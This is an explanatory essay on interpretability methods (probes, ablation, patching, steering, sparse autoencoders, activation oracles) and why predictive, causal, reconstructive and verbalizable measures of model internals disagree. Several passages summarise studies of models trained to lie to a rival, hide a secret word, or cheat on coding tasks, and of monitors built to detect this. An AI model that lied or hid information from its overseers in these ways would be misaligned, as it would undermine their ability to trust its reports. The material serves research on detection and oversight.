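# Predictive, verbalizable, reconstructive and causal content in model internals, and why the measures disagree

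## Activations and four questions to ask of them

A language model is a program that continues a text one piece at a time. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how models work inside, predict facts about the text from these activations, translate them into sentences, compress and rebuild them, and alter them to see whether the output changes. Any of these methods can lead researchers to claim that "the model represents X". The claim means something different for each method, so it can be true in one sense and false in another. For example, a property may be easy to predict from an activation but have no effect on the output, or it may determine the output while accounting for less than one percent of the activation's variation.

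### From text to vectors

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, that is, an ordered list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the arithmetic for the transformer, the standard design of current language models. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

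vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The running vector at a token position is the *residual stream*. An *activation* here means the vector a model holds at one layer and one token position. Since the stream is a running sum, an activation in it is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Real models also rescale the vector along the way, but interpretability work often leaves this step out of its equations.

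The vectors are long. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming the directions in activation space. A prompt of a hundred tokens therefore produces about 13 million numbers in its residual stream, counting one activation per layer and position. The much older GPT-2-small has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

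After the last layer, the model uses the *unembedding matrix* to turn the activation at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. This matrix is a fixed table with one row per token. To score a token, the model multiplies its row with the activation, number by number, and adds up the products. It then converts the scores into probabilities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes how the residual stream changes from encoding little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer to encoding the prediction of the next token at the last. The activations in between hold the intermediate results of the model's computation.

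A single number in an activation seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers look for a *direction*, a line in activation space along which some property varies. To find where an activation lies along a direction, they multiply each number in the activation by the corresponding number in the direction and add the results, as the unembedding matrix does. If the result is high for French text and low for English text, the direction tracks the language.

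Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that this simple operation works because of the model's architecture. The unembedding matrix is a linear map, and so is the part of attention that carries content between positions, so a weighted sum must be able to read any information that passes through either. They tested the idea by training a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the unembedding matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same activations reached about 20%. On some training runs the linear structure appeared anyway, and the linear classifier succeeded. Directions are therefore likely to capture information that linear parts of the model pass along, but less likely to capture information that only nonlinear parts use.

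### The tools

Seven tools come up again and again in this field:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations.
- *Ablation* removes part of an activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value.
- *Patching* replaces part or all of an activation with its value from a run on another input.
- *Steering* adds a direction to an activation in order to push the output a certain way.
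- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries, called features, in a large learned dictionary.
- A *lens* converts an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens.
- A *trained reader* is a language model that takes someone else's activation as input and produces text about it.

Ablation, patching and steering are interventions, in which researchers run the model with and without a change to its activations and compare the outputs. The other four methods are *readouts*, which turn an activation into a label, a score, a text or a rebuilt vector without changing the model's run.

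### Four questions

Suppose a model has just processed a passage in French. Someone who picks out one activation can ask:

- What can I predict from it? If a probe can tell French passages from English ones, the language belongs to the activation's *predictive content*.
- What happens if I change it? If an edit makes the model continue in English, the edited part has *causal content* for that behaviour.
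- How much of it can I rebuild from a summary? Whatever a compressed code or a description preserves is its *reconstructive content*.
- What can be put into words? If the model answers "French" when asked, or a trained reader produces "French" from the activation, the language is *verbalizable content*.

The answer to each of these questions depends on a further choice. Predictive content depends on the kind of decoder used. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorizing word identities, which is why researchers also run control tasks with random labels. Causal content depends on which behaviour is measured, since an edit may change the model's answer to one question and leave every other output unchanged.

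Reconstructive content depends on how one scores the rebuilt vector. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) defines FVE as 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and the mean scores 0. FVE weights all squared error equally, regardless of how the model uses the part of the activation where the error occurs.

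### Two speakers

Verbalizable content depends on whether the words come from the model itself, which can output text about its own state when asked, or from an outside reader. The two are distinct even when one began as a copy of the other. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trained language models to answer questions about activations, gives each its own prompt. The target prompt goes into the model under study, and the oracle prompt contains a question and the activations taken from that model. The describing model of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also starts as a copy of its target, but it is then trained separately, first to summarize text and then to produce descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation. Its own weights generate these descriptions, and some of them are false. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the text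 never mentions.

An activation oracle can name a word that the model itself has been trained not to say. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to give clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without naming it. They then passed the copies' activations to an oracle trained only on the original model. The oracle named the exact word 93% of the time when the copies were giving clues. The clues themselves could explain part of that success, but recovery remained strong when the copies were producing uninformative text.

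The failure can be in the outside reader. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained oracles on activations from the same copies that were hiding a word. In the condition with the clearest effect, exact recovery was 35% for these oracles, compared with 94% for the oracle trained on the original model and 71% for oracles trained on copies with some other secret. A linear probe could still find the missing word inside an oracle that did not output it. So when a reader leaves something out, the activation may well contain it, and the reader's training may be responsible for the omission.

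Some systems fall between the two speakers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and has access to its computation, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant's behaviour. On five tests for problems such as lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the paper measured how often each method ranked a bad case above a good one, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the assistant directly scored 0.776 on average, an activation oracle 0.796 and the observer 0.907. Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that access to the assistant's own computation helped. Because the observer has an insider's access but is trained as an outsider, a claim that some content is "verbalizable"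 should specify which system can verbalize it.

### A worked example with four coordinates

In a real model, nobody knows in advance what each part of an activation does. It helps to start with an invented example where we do know, so we can check each method against the truth.

Toss two fair coins that have nothing to do with each other. Let s be +1 or −1 according to the first coin, and t be +1 or −1 according to the second. A tiny model has the activation

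(3t, s, 0.2s, 0.2s)

and produces two outputs. Its task answer is the sign of coordinate 3. Its spoken report, the output it gives when asked about s, is the sign of coordinate 4. Nothing in the model takes coordinate 1 or coordinate 2 as input. One can think of s as the language of a passage, French or English, and of t as some unrelated fact about it. As long as nobody interferes, both outputs equal s every time.

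| Coordinate | Value | Share of variance | Share of squared probe weight | Output it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3t | 89.3% | 0% | none |
| 2 | s | 9.9% | 92.6% | none |
| 3 | 0.2s | 0.4% | 3.7% | task answer |
| 4 | 0.2s | 0.4% | 3.7% | spoken report |

**Rebuilding the activation.** Every coordinate has mean zero, so its variance is its average square. The four variances are 9, 1, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 10.08. A code that stores coordinate 1 and fills in zero for the rest has an average squared error of 1.08, against 10.08 for always guessing the mean, so its FVE is 1 − 1.08/10.08, or 89.3%. But the rebuilt vector, (3t, 0, 0, 0), contains no information about s, so a guess of s from it will be right half the time. If we put this vector back into the model, coordinates 3 and 4 are zero and neither output has a sign. A code that stores only coordinates 3 and 4 has an FVE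 of 0.8%, but it preserves both outputs on every run.

Real activations can be just as lopsided. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models it examined. The paper's SAEs for one of these models, Qwen-2.5-7B, explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside that direction. Unlike coordinate 1, the real direction has a function. It comes from a few enormous values that draw attention to particular tokens, and earlier work cited in the paper found that removing the weights behind such values can severely damage a model.

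Properties that researchers care about often account for less of the variance in activations than other directions do. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction that separates true statements from false ones accounted for 7.5% of the variance on average over nine tasks, while the largest direction orthogonal to it accounted for 26.9%. The truth direction's share ranged from 0.5% on one task to 29.3% on another, so a property's importance has no fixed relation to its share of the variance.

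**Probing for s.** A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. With weights w1 to w4, its output on this activation is

3·w1·t + (w2 + 0.2·w3 + 0.2·w4)·s

For this to equal s on every run, w1 must be zero and the bracket must equal 1. Many sets of weights satisfy both conditions. The least-norm probe is the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which here is (0, 1, 0.2, 0.2)/1.08, or roughly (0, 0.926, 0.185, 0.185). It predicts s perfectly, but it puts 1/1.08 = 92.6% of its squared weight on coordinate 2, which the model never uses. Coordinate 2 carries s at five times the size of the coordinates that matter, so putting most of the weight there keeps the norm small.

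Setting coordinate 2 to zero changes the activation to (3t, 0, 0.2s, 0.2s) and leaves both outputs unchanged. The probe still gets the sign right, but its score shrinks from s to about 0.07s.

Something similar happens with real probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke probes down into SAE features and found that many of the features with large weights help to diagnose a behaviour without driving it. It also found a subset that influenced both the probe's predictions and the model's behaviour, so a large weight alone doesn't show whether a feature drives the behaviour.

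Weights can also mislead in a way that people who decode brain signals know well. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, a brain-imaging study, warns that a feature can get a large weight because it helps to cancel noise in other features, even if it carries no information about the thing being decoded. The same thing happens in our example if we change coordinate 2 from s to s + 3t. The least-norm probe then subtracts coordinate 1 to remove the 3t, and 43% of its squared weight lands on coordinate 1, which still carries no information about s.

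**Changing one coordinate at a time.** Flipping the sign of coordinate 3 in the original activation gives (3t, s, −0.2s, 0.2s). The task answer becomes wrong, but the spoken report is still right. Flipping coordinate 4 instead makes the report wrong and leaves the answer unchanged. Before the edit, coordinates 3 and 4 are equal on every run, so no probe or other purely observational method could tell them apart, however much data it had. Only an intervention can show that coordinate 3 feeds the answer and coordinate 4 feeds the report.

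Researchers usually can't edit separate coordinates, so they edit a direction, often one that a probe found. The part of the activation that depends on s is s times (0, 1, 0.2, 0.2), which lies entirely along the probe's direction. Removing that direction from the activation therefore leaves (3t, 0, 0, 0) and destroys both outputs. If we instead patch in the value along this direction from a run where s has the opposite sign, both outputs flip.

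The probe had, in a sense, found what the model uses, but only 7.4% of the direction's squared length lies in coordinates 3 and 4, and the other 92.6% does not contribute to the effect. The successful intervention does not show which part of the direction mattered. That requires splitting the direction and testing the parts separately. Removing the rest of the direction has the full effect even when the coordinate 2 part is left in place, and removing only the coordinate 2 part has no effect.

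A mixed direction can mislead even more than it did in the coin example. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that takes a number x, computes the hidden vector (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output is x. The first coordinate varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant: it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were not. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch from an input x′ along an equal mix of the first two coordinates. The hidden vector becomes ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output becomes x′, exactly as if we had patched the third coordinate. The patch succeeds even though its direction contains none of the parts that the model uses, whereas the probe direction in the coin example did contain them.

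Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when an activation is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy network the sum is exact. Patching the whole hidden vector changes the output by x′ − x. The third coordinate and the equal mix each contribute x′ − x, and the remaining direction, the first coordinate minus the second, contributes −(x′ − x), which cancels the mix. Patching only the mix changes the output because it leaves out the direction that would cancel its effect. Makelov and colleagues caution that in their own example, rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the "illusory" and "real" directions, so the labels are partly a matter of convention in such a small network. In a real transformer, they argue, a rotation like that would have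 to mix separate components of the model.

**Silencing the report.** The last change sets coordinate 4 to zero, which makes the coin activation (3t, s, 0.2s, 0). The spoken report no longer has a sign, so it doesn't reveal s. The model is still using s, because its task answer is still right. An outside reader with access to the whole activation can also still name s, from coordinate 2 or 3. So s is verbalizable by the reader but not by the model, and the model's failure to report s is not evidence that it has stopped using s.

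Experiments suggest that a small part of an activation can account for most of its effect on what a model reports. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens, which links activations to the words they make the model more likely to say, to split concept vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 into two parts. The part built from word directions held a median of 6–7% of a vector's variance. After the model was asked to think of an item, swapping in this part of another item's vector put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger remainder, scaled to the same size.

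In the coin example, an outside reader can also miss information. Suppose it is trained to write descriptions from which someone can rebuild the activation, but may state only one fact. Stating t gives an FVE of 89.3%, compared with 10.7% for s. The best-scoring reader will therefore always state t and omit s, the only fact that either output depends on.

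## Predictive content: what can be decoded from an activation

A linear probe recovered s perfectly from the coin activation (3t, s, 0.2s, 0.2s). Suppose we want to know whether the two coins match, which they do when s·t = 1. The activation contains both coins, so a decoder that multiplies the first two coordinates is right every time. A linear regression does no better than guessing the average, because neither s nor t alone correlates with their product. The data can also make a probe's result ambiguous. If the coins match on every toss in the data, s and t are always equal, and a probe for s may rely on t instead.

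Predictive content depends on the target, the data distribution and the class of decoders, so a claim about it must specify all three. The *predictive content* of an activation about a target is how much better the best decoder in the class predicts the target, on data from that distribution, than the best guess made without the activation.

### Input, correct answer and coming output

A probe's target can be a property of the input, the correct answer to a question in the input, or the output the model is about to produce. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, separated these for three-digit addition. They gave the open model Gemma 2 2B problems such as 652+185 and took its activations at the equals sign. In this example, the input properties are the digits of 652 and 185, the correct answer's first digit is 8, and the output's first digit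 is whichever one the model is about to write. When the model is right, its output matches the correct answer, so Sun and colleagues balanced their 800 problems between right and wrong answers and trained separate probes for these two targets. In the final layers, several kinds of probe recovered both the correct digit and the model's digit with over 90% accuracy.

Sun and colleagues think the probes got the true digit by refining partial, noisy information about the result that was already in the activation, rather than by reading the two numbers and adding them. At layer 5, small neural-network probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy, but no probe could find the sum until much later layers.

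A probe could be predicting any of the three targets if they always match in its training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained on this game lied to the rival on every test trial. Jayabahu then trained a probe to predict the bit using only ally conversations, where the bit in the input, the correct answer and the answer the model should give are all the same.

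On rival conversations, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so chance is 0.5. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the bit, so the same scores predict that answer with an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. The low AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. We can't tell from the ally conversations whether the probe measures the bit or the prescribed answer.

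A probe trained on both kinds of conversation predicted the bit perfectly in the same layer. The bit was therefore still recoverable, but this probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The probe may also just be decoding information copied from the prompt. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two queue lengths, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated the bit.

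Correctness is also easy to confuse with the model's own opinion of its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected right and wrong answers from four models and asked each model whether it believed its answer. Using only the correctness labels, Lu took the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers on one subject, mathematics or films, and used it to score answers on the other. In all eight comparisons, wrong answers that the model believed tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected.

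### Mutual information

Information theory offers a measure that needs no choice of decoder. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about a target Y, which is one bit for a fair coin. The *mutual information* between an activation A and Y is the uncertainty that knowing A removes:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

A model computes the activation A from its input X, and computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else (the *data-processing inequality*), so I(A; Y) ≤ I(X; Y). If Y is the language of a passage, the text already determines it, and no activation can carry more information about it than the text does. The activation at one position can gain information about Y from layer to layer, since attention brings it in from other positions, but it can never hold more than the full input does.

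Mutual information is also too permissive, because it counts anything an unlimited decoder could recover. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with infinite computing power could decrypt them, even though anyone without it learns nothing from them. Similarly, the activations of an untrained network that merely scrambles its input could have as much mutual information with the language a passage is written in as those of a trained network.

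### Usable information

Xu and colleagues put the decoder back into the definition. Let V be the class of decoders someone is allowed to use, where each decoder assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Then:

- H_V(Y | A) is the lowest average of −log(probability assigned to the true value) that any decoder in V reaches when it has A.
- H_V(Y) is the lowest average that any decoder in V reaches without A.
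- The *usable information* is I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A).

If V, the set of allowed decoders, contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance, usable information is proportional to the target's variance times R², the share of that variance the regression explains. Xu and colleagues require V to let a decoder ignore the activation, so usable information is never negative.

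Usable information can rise with processing. Let V be the set of logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers that output probabilities, and let the target be whether the two coins match. From an activation (s, t), the best logistic regression gives both outcomes a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. Now let the next layer add a third coordinate, making the activation (s, t, s·t). A logistic regression can use the new coordinate to give the correct answer a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit for both activations. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computation like this makes existing information easier to use without creating new information, so it doesn't violate the data-processing inequality.

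Probing by layer makes sense because layers can change how easily a probe reads information. In the addition problems, the activations at layer 5 already determined the sum, but only later layers put it in a form that simple probes could read.

Usable information also has a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as what a decoder can learn about the target from the activation beyond what another variable already provides. If that variable is the wording of the question, the conditional version measures the information about the target that the activation adds to the wording.

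### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only do well on this task by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

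| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorize nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Judged by accuracy alone, layer 1 also ranks ahead of layer 2, and layer 2 ranks barely ahead of a network whose layers above the word vectors were untrained, but selectivity is higher for layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1 and from the untrained network, and that probes use it as a shortcut.

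Control tasks also have a weakness, because they rely on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Activations encode word identity, and a fixed random tag is a function of word identity, so the activations can help a probe predict the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. This would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that a property is missing. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends control tasks, with this caveat.

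### How researchers check probes now

Giving each word a random label works as a baseline for probes of grammar, where the same word recurs thousands of times. Recent probes mostly predict properties of a whole question or answer, such as truth, and need other baselines.

**Comparison with the input text alone.** *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that had only the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty. The probes read activations from before the first word of the answer. At distinguishing upcoming refusals from confident wrong answers, they beat the best text classifier by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. At predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would be correct, they gained only 2.4 points, which was within the noise.

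*Structured but Silent* (2026) ran a tougher version of this test. It trained probes to predict which capabilities a query calls for, then tried them on 220 queries worded to fool a keyword classifier. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79% right, compared with about 62% for three text-based classifiers.

**The model's own confidence.** A truth probe may only detect information already available in the model's output. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) therefore compared probes with the model's yes-or-no confidence, using the half of the statements the model was most certain about. On one standard set of true and false statements, a logistic probe passed this test for all fifteen models.

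In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in three architectures and got scores of 0.60–0.68 with random weights, compared with 0.76–0.84 after training. Random layers preserve some of the similarity between the input's word vectors, so the baseline for a trained network should be the untrained network's score rather than 0.5.

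Training a probe on shuffled labels shows what score the procedure gives when the labels are unrelated to the examples. Lu ran this test and another with random directions, and the real results fell outside the range of both in every comparison.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written-out reasoning and patched each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which patches would produce the correct answer. Because activations from the same piece of reasoning resemble each other, they put all activations from a given question in either the training set or the test set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.84 on new questions from the same task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a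 different type.

A probe can score perfectly without separating its target from the source of the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems, and got 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when they subtracted everything that a linear model could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. They conclude that the probes had detected format. But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so subtracting the source also subtracts any linear trace of the reasoning type. The experiment therefore can't establish whether the probes detected format or reasoning type. Distinguishing the two would require several types of problem from the same source.

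### Why a model carries information it does not use

A probe can pass all of these tests and still decode information that has no effect on the model's output. This can happen in at least three ways.

A probe can predict a label by reading a correlated feature. Suppose a model tracks whether a text is formal, because formality affects the next word, and most of the formal texts in a probe's data are legal documents. A probe for "legal" can then do well by reading formality. Later layers use the formality, and would treat a formal wedding invitation the same way as a legal document. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about refusals. If a probe predicts refusals from some layer, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer could encode something else that affects both the activation and the refusal.

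A probe may also decode a property that the model doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could decode certain grammatical properties from models trained on versions of a task where those properties were no help. The models started from random word vectors, so nothing carried over from earlier training.

A probe can decode information that the model no longer uses. Suppose layer 5 adds a direction that encodes a passage's language, layer 8 uses it to choose between two meanings of a word, and no later layer uses it. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the direction stays there unless a later layer adds its opposite. If the direction does little harm, training does little to remove it, and a probe at layer 20 will still find the language.

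*Information needed at other positions.* In the text "Marie grew up in Lyon. Her first language was", a model may already compute at "Lyon" that the language is French, although this doesn't help predict the full stop that comes next. Attention can later copy this information to "was", where it helps predict the next word. If so, a probe at "Lyon" will find French, but changing it there need not affect the next token, and changing it there in a layer after attention has copied it may have no effect at all.

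Training can widen the gap between what is decodable and what matters most for prediction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* examined two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points in training. It measured a probe's selectivity and how strongly the prediction error responded to small changes along the probe's directions, compared with changes along a control probe's directions. Selectivity usually kept rising, but for parts of speech in Pythia-1B, the response peaked within the first thousand or so of 143,000 training steps and then declined, though it stayed above the control.

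### A failed probe does not show absence

In the addition problems, a linear regression that predicted the digit as a single number from 0 to 9 failed in every layer. A probe that placed the digits around a circle reached about 92% accuracy on the same activations. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, so no single direction runs through the digits in order. A logistic regression with a separate direction for each digit also succeeded. It too is a linear probe, so a report that a linear probe failed is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

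A larger class of decoders would detect more, but with limited data it would also overfit more. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information, and this bound grows with the complexity of the class, so using more powerful probes will not establish whether something is absent. The choice of layer also matters, since a study of the inferred bit that stopped at layer 16 would have found nothing.

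Information can also take a different form for each question. On a set of questions about causes, Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance. For each question, they then averaged the activations that had led to the correct answer when patched in, and subtracted half the average of those that had not. Rotating the activation to point in the resulting direction raised the model's accuracy on these questions from 56% to 86%. They needed the correct answers to build the directions, so the method can't be used to solve new questions. But it showed that the activations the probe could not tell apart differed in a way that affected the answer.

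## Causal content: what interventions show

Mehrafarin and Konstas found the difference that their probe had missed by editing activations and measuring the model's accuracy. Edits like these test *causal content*: whatever in an activation changes a stated behaviour when someone applies a stated intervention in a stated set of contexts. If Y(x) is a number that measures the behaviour on input x, the size of the effect is

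average over contexts x of [Y(x) with the activation edited − Y(x)]

The result can depend on the choice of Y. In the coin model, with activation (3t, s, 0.2s, 0.2s), flipping coordinate 3 changes every task answer from s to −s. If Y is the answer itself, it changes by −2 when s is 1 and by +2 when s is −1, so the average effect is zero. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect is −1.

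The effect of an edit also depends on where in the text it is made. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a rhyming couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, ended with "rabbit". They suppressed features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened one for "green", making this edit at one token position at a time. It changed the probability of the last word only at the line break before the second line.

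### Three ways to edit a direction

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length 1. The weighted sum v·h gives the position of h along v. The examples use h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so v·h = 2.6.

| Intervention | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (v·h)v | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Patching from another activation g | h + (v·g − v·h)v | (0.84, −1.88) if v·g = −1 |
| Steering with strength α | h + αv | (4.2, 2.6) if α = 2 |

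Ablation sets the component of the activation h along v to zero, patching sets it to the component of g along v, and steering shifts it by α. All three leave the rest of h unchanged. The model may never produce a component of zero, so researchers often use the average instead. Patching uses a value from a real run, but combining it with the rest of h may still give an activation that no input would produce.

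### Sufficiency, necessity and mediation

Researchers use interventions to support three different claims about an internal state: that altering it can change the behaviour (*sufficiency*), that the behaviour needs it (*necessity*), and that it carries the input's effect to the output in the unaltered run (*mediation*). Three tiny models show how these come apart:

- **y = s + 2d**, where s is the input and d is always 0. Setting d to 1 changes the output, but the output doesn't need d, and d carries nothing.
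- **y = c·s**, where c is always 1. Setting c to 0 destroys the output, so the output needs c. But c is the same for every input, so it can't carry any difference between inputs.
- **y = x + b**, where x copies the input u, and b is a backup that equals 0 unless someone alters x, in which case it equals u. In the unaltered run, x carries the whole signal. Setting x to 0 still leaves y = u, so the output doesn't need x. This model comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*.

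Testing mediation requires two inputs, A and B, that produce different outputs, and two experiments. The first runs A with the state patched in from B, to see whether the output changes to B's. The second runs B with the state clamped at its value from A. If the difference in output disappears, it had been passing through that state.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might compute the state first and then the capital, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences.

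Lindsey and colleagues first built a substitute for part of the model by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added error terms to make up the remaining difference. They then traced which features strengthened which others. In the substitute, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A shortcut to the answer operated alongside this path.

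They tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then output "Sacramento".

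The swap changed the model's answer, so later layers use the Texas features. Damage alone wouldn't explain why the model produced California's capital in particular. And because "Dallas" was still in the prompt, a memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't be all that determines the answer.

The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than removing them and could overpower a shortcut that normally contributes. One could measure the shares by running the Oakland prompt with the state features clamped at their Texas values and checking how far the output still moves towards "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with something other than a US state took a larger edit than replacing it with another state,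 and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the computation.

The features also belong to the transcoder rather than the original model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that two mechanisms with identical outputs count as equally faithful, even if the transcoder's readable parts match nothing in the original. They add that the original model itself produced "Sacramento", and that a badly wrong substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The swap therefore reduces the doubt about whether the features match the original model's mechanism, but doesn't remove it.

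Some of the agreement between substitute and original is guaranteed by the method. Lindsey and colleagues clamp activations up to a chosen layer during an edit, so effects on features before that layer must match the substitute's predictions. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas prompt is a selected success.

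### When an intervention creates an effect

An edit may change the output simply because it disrupts the model. The standard control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and position. If they change the behaviour as often as the chosen direction does, the effect isn't specific to that direction.

This control is easy to pass because a random edit barely changes the activation along any particular direction that later layers use. Makelov and colleagues note that two random directions in GPT-2-small's residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A stricter control uses the difference between the activations of two unrelated prompts as the edit, scaled to the same length.

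Steering sometimes works only at strengths far outside the normal range, up to ten times a feature's highest observed value in one earlier study. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven open model families, a layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the two is about −0.2.

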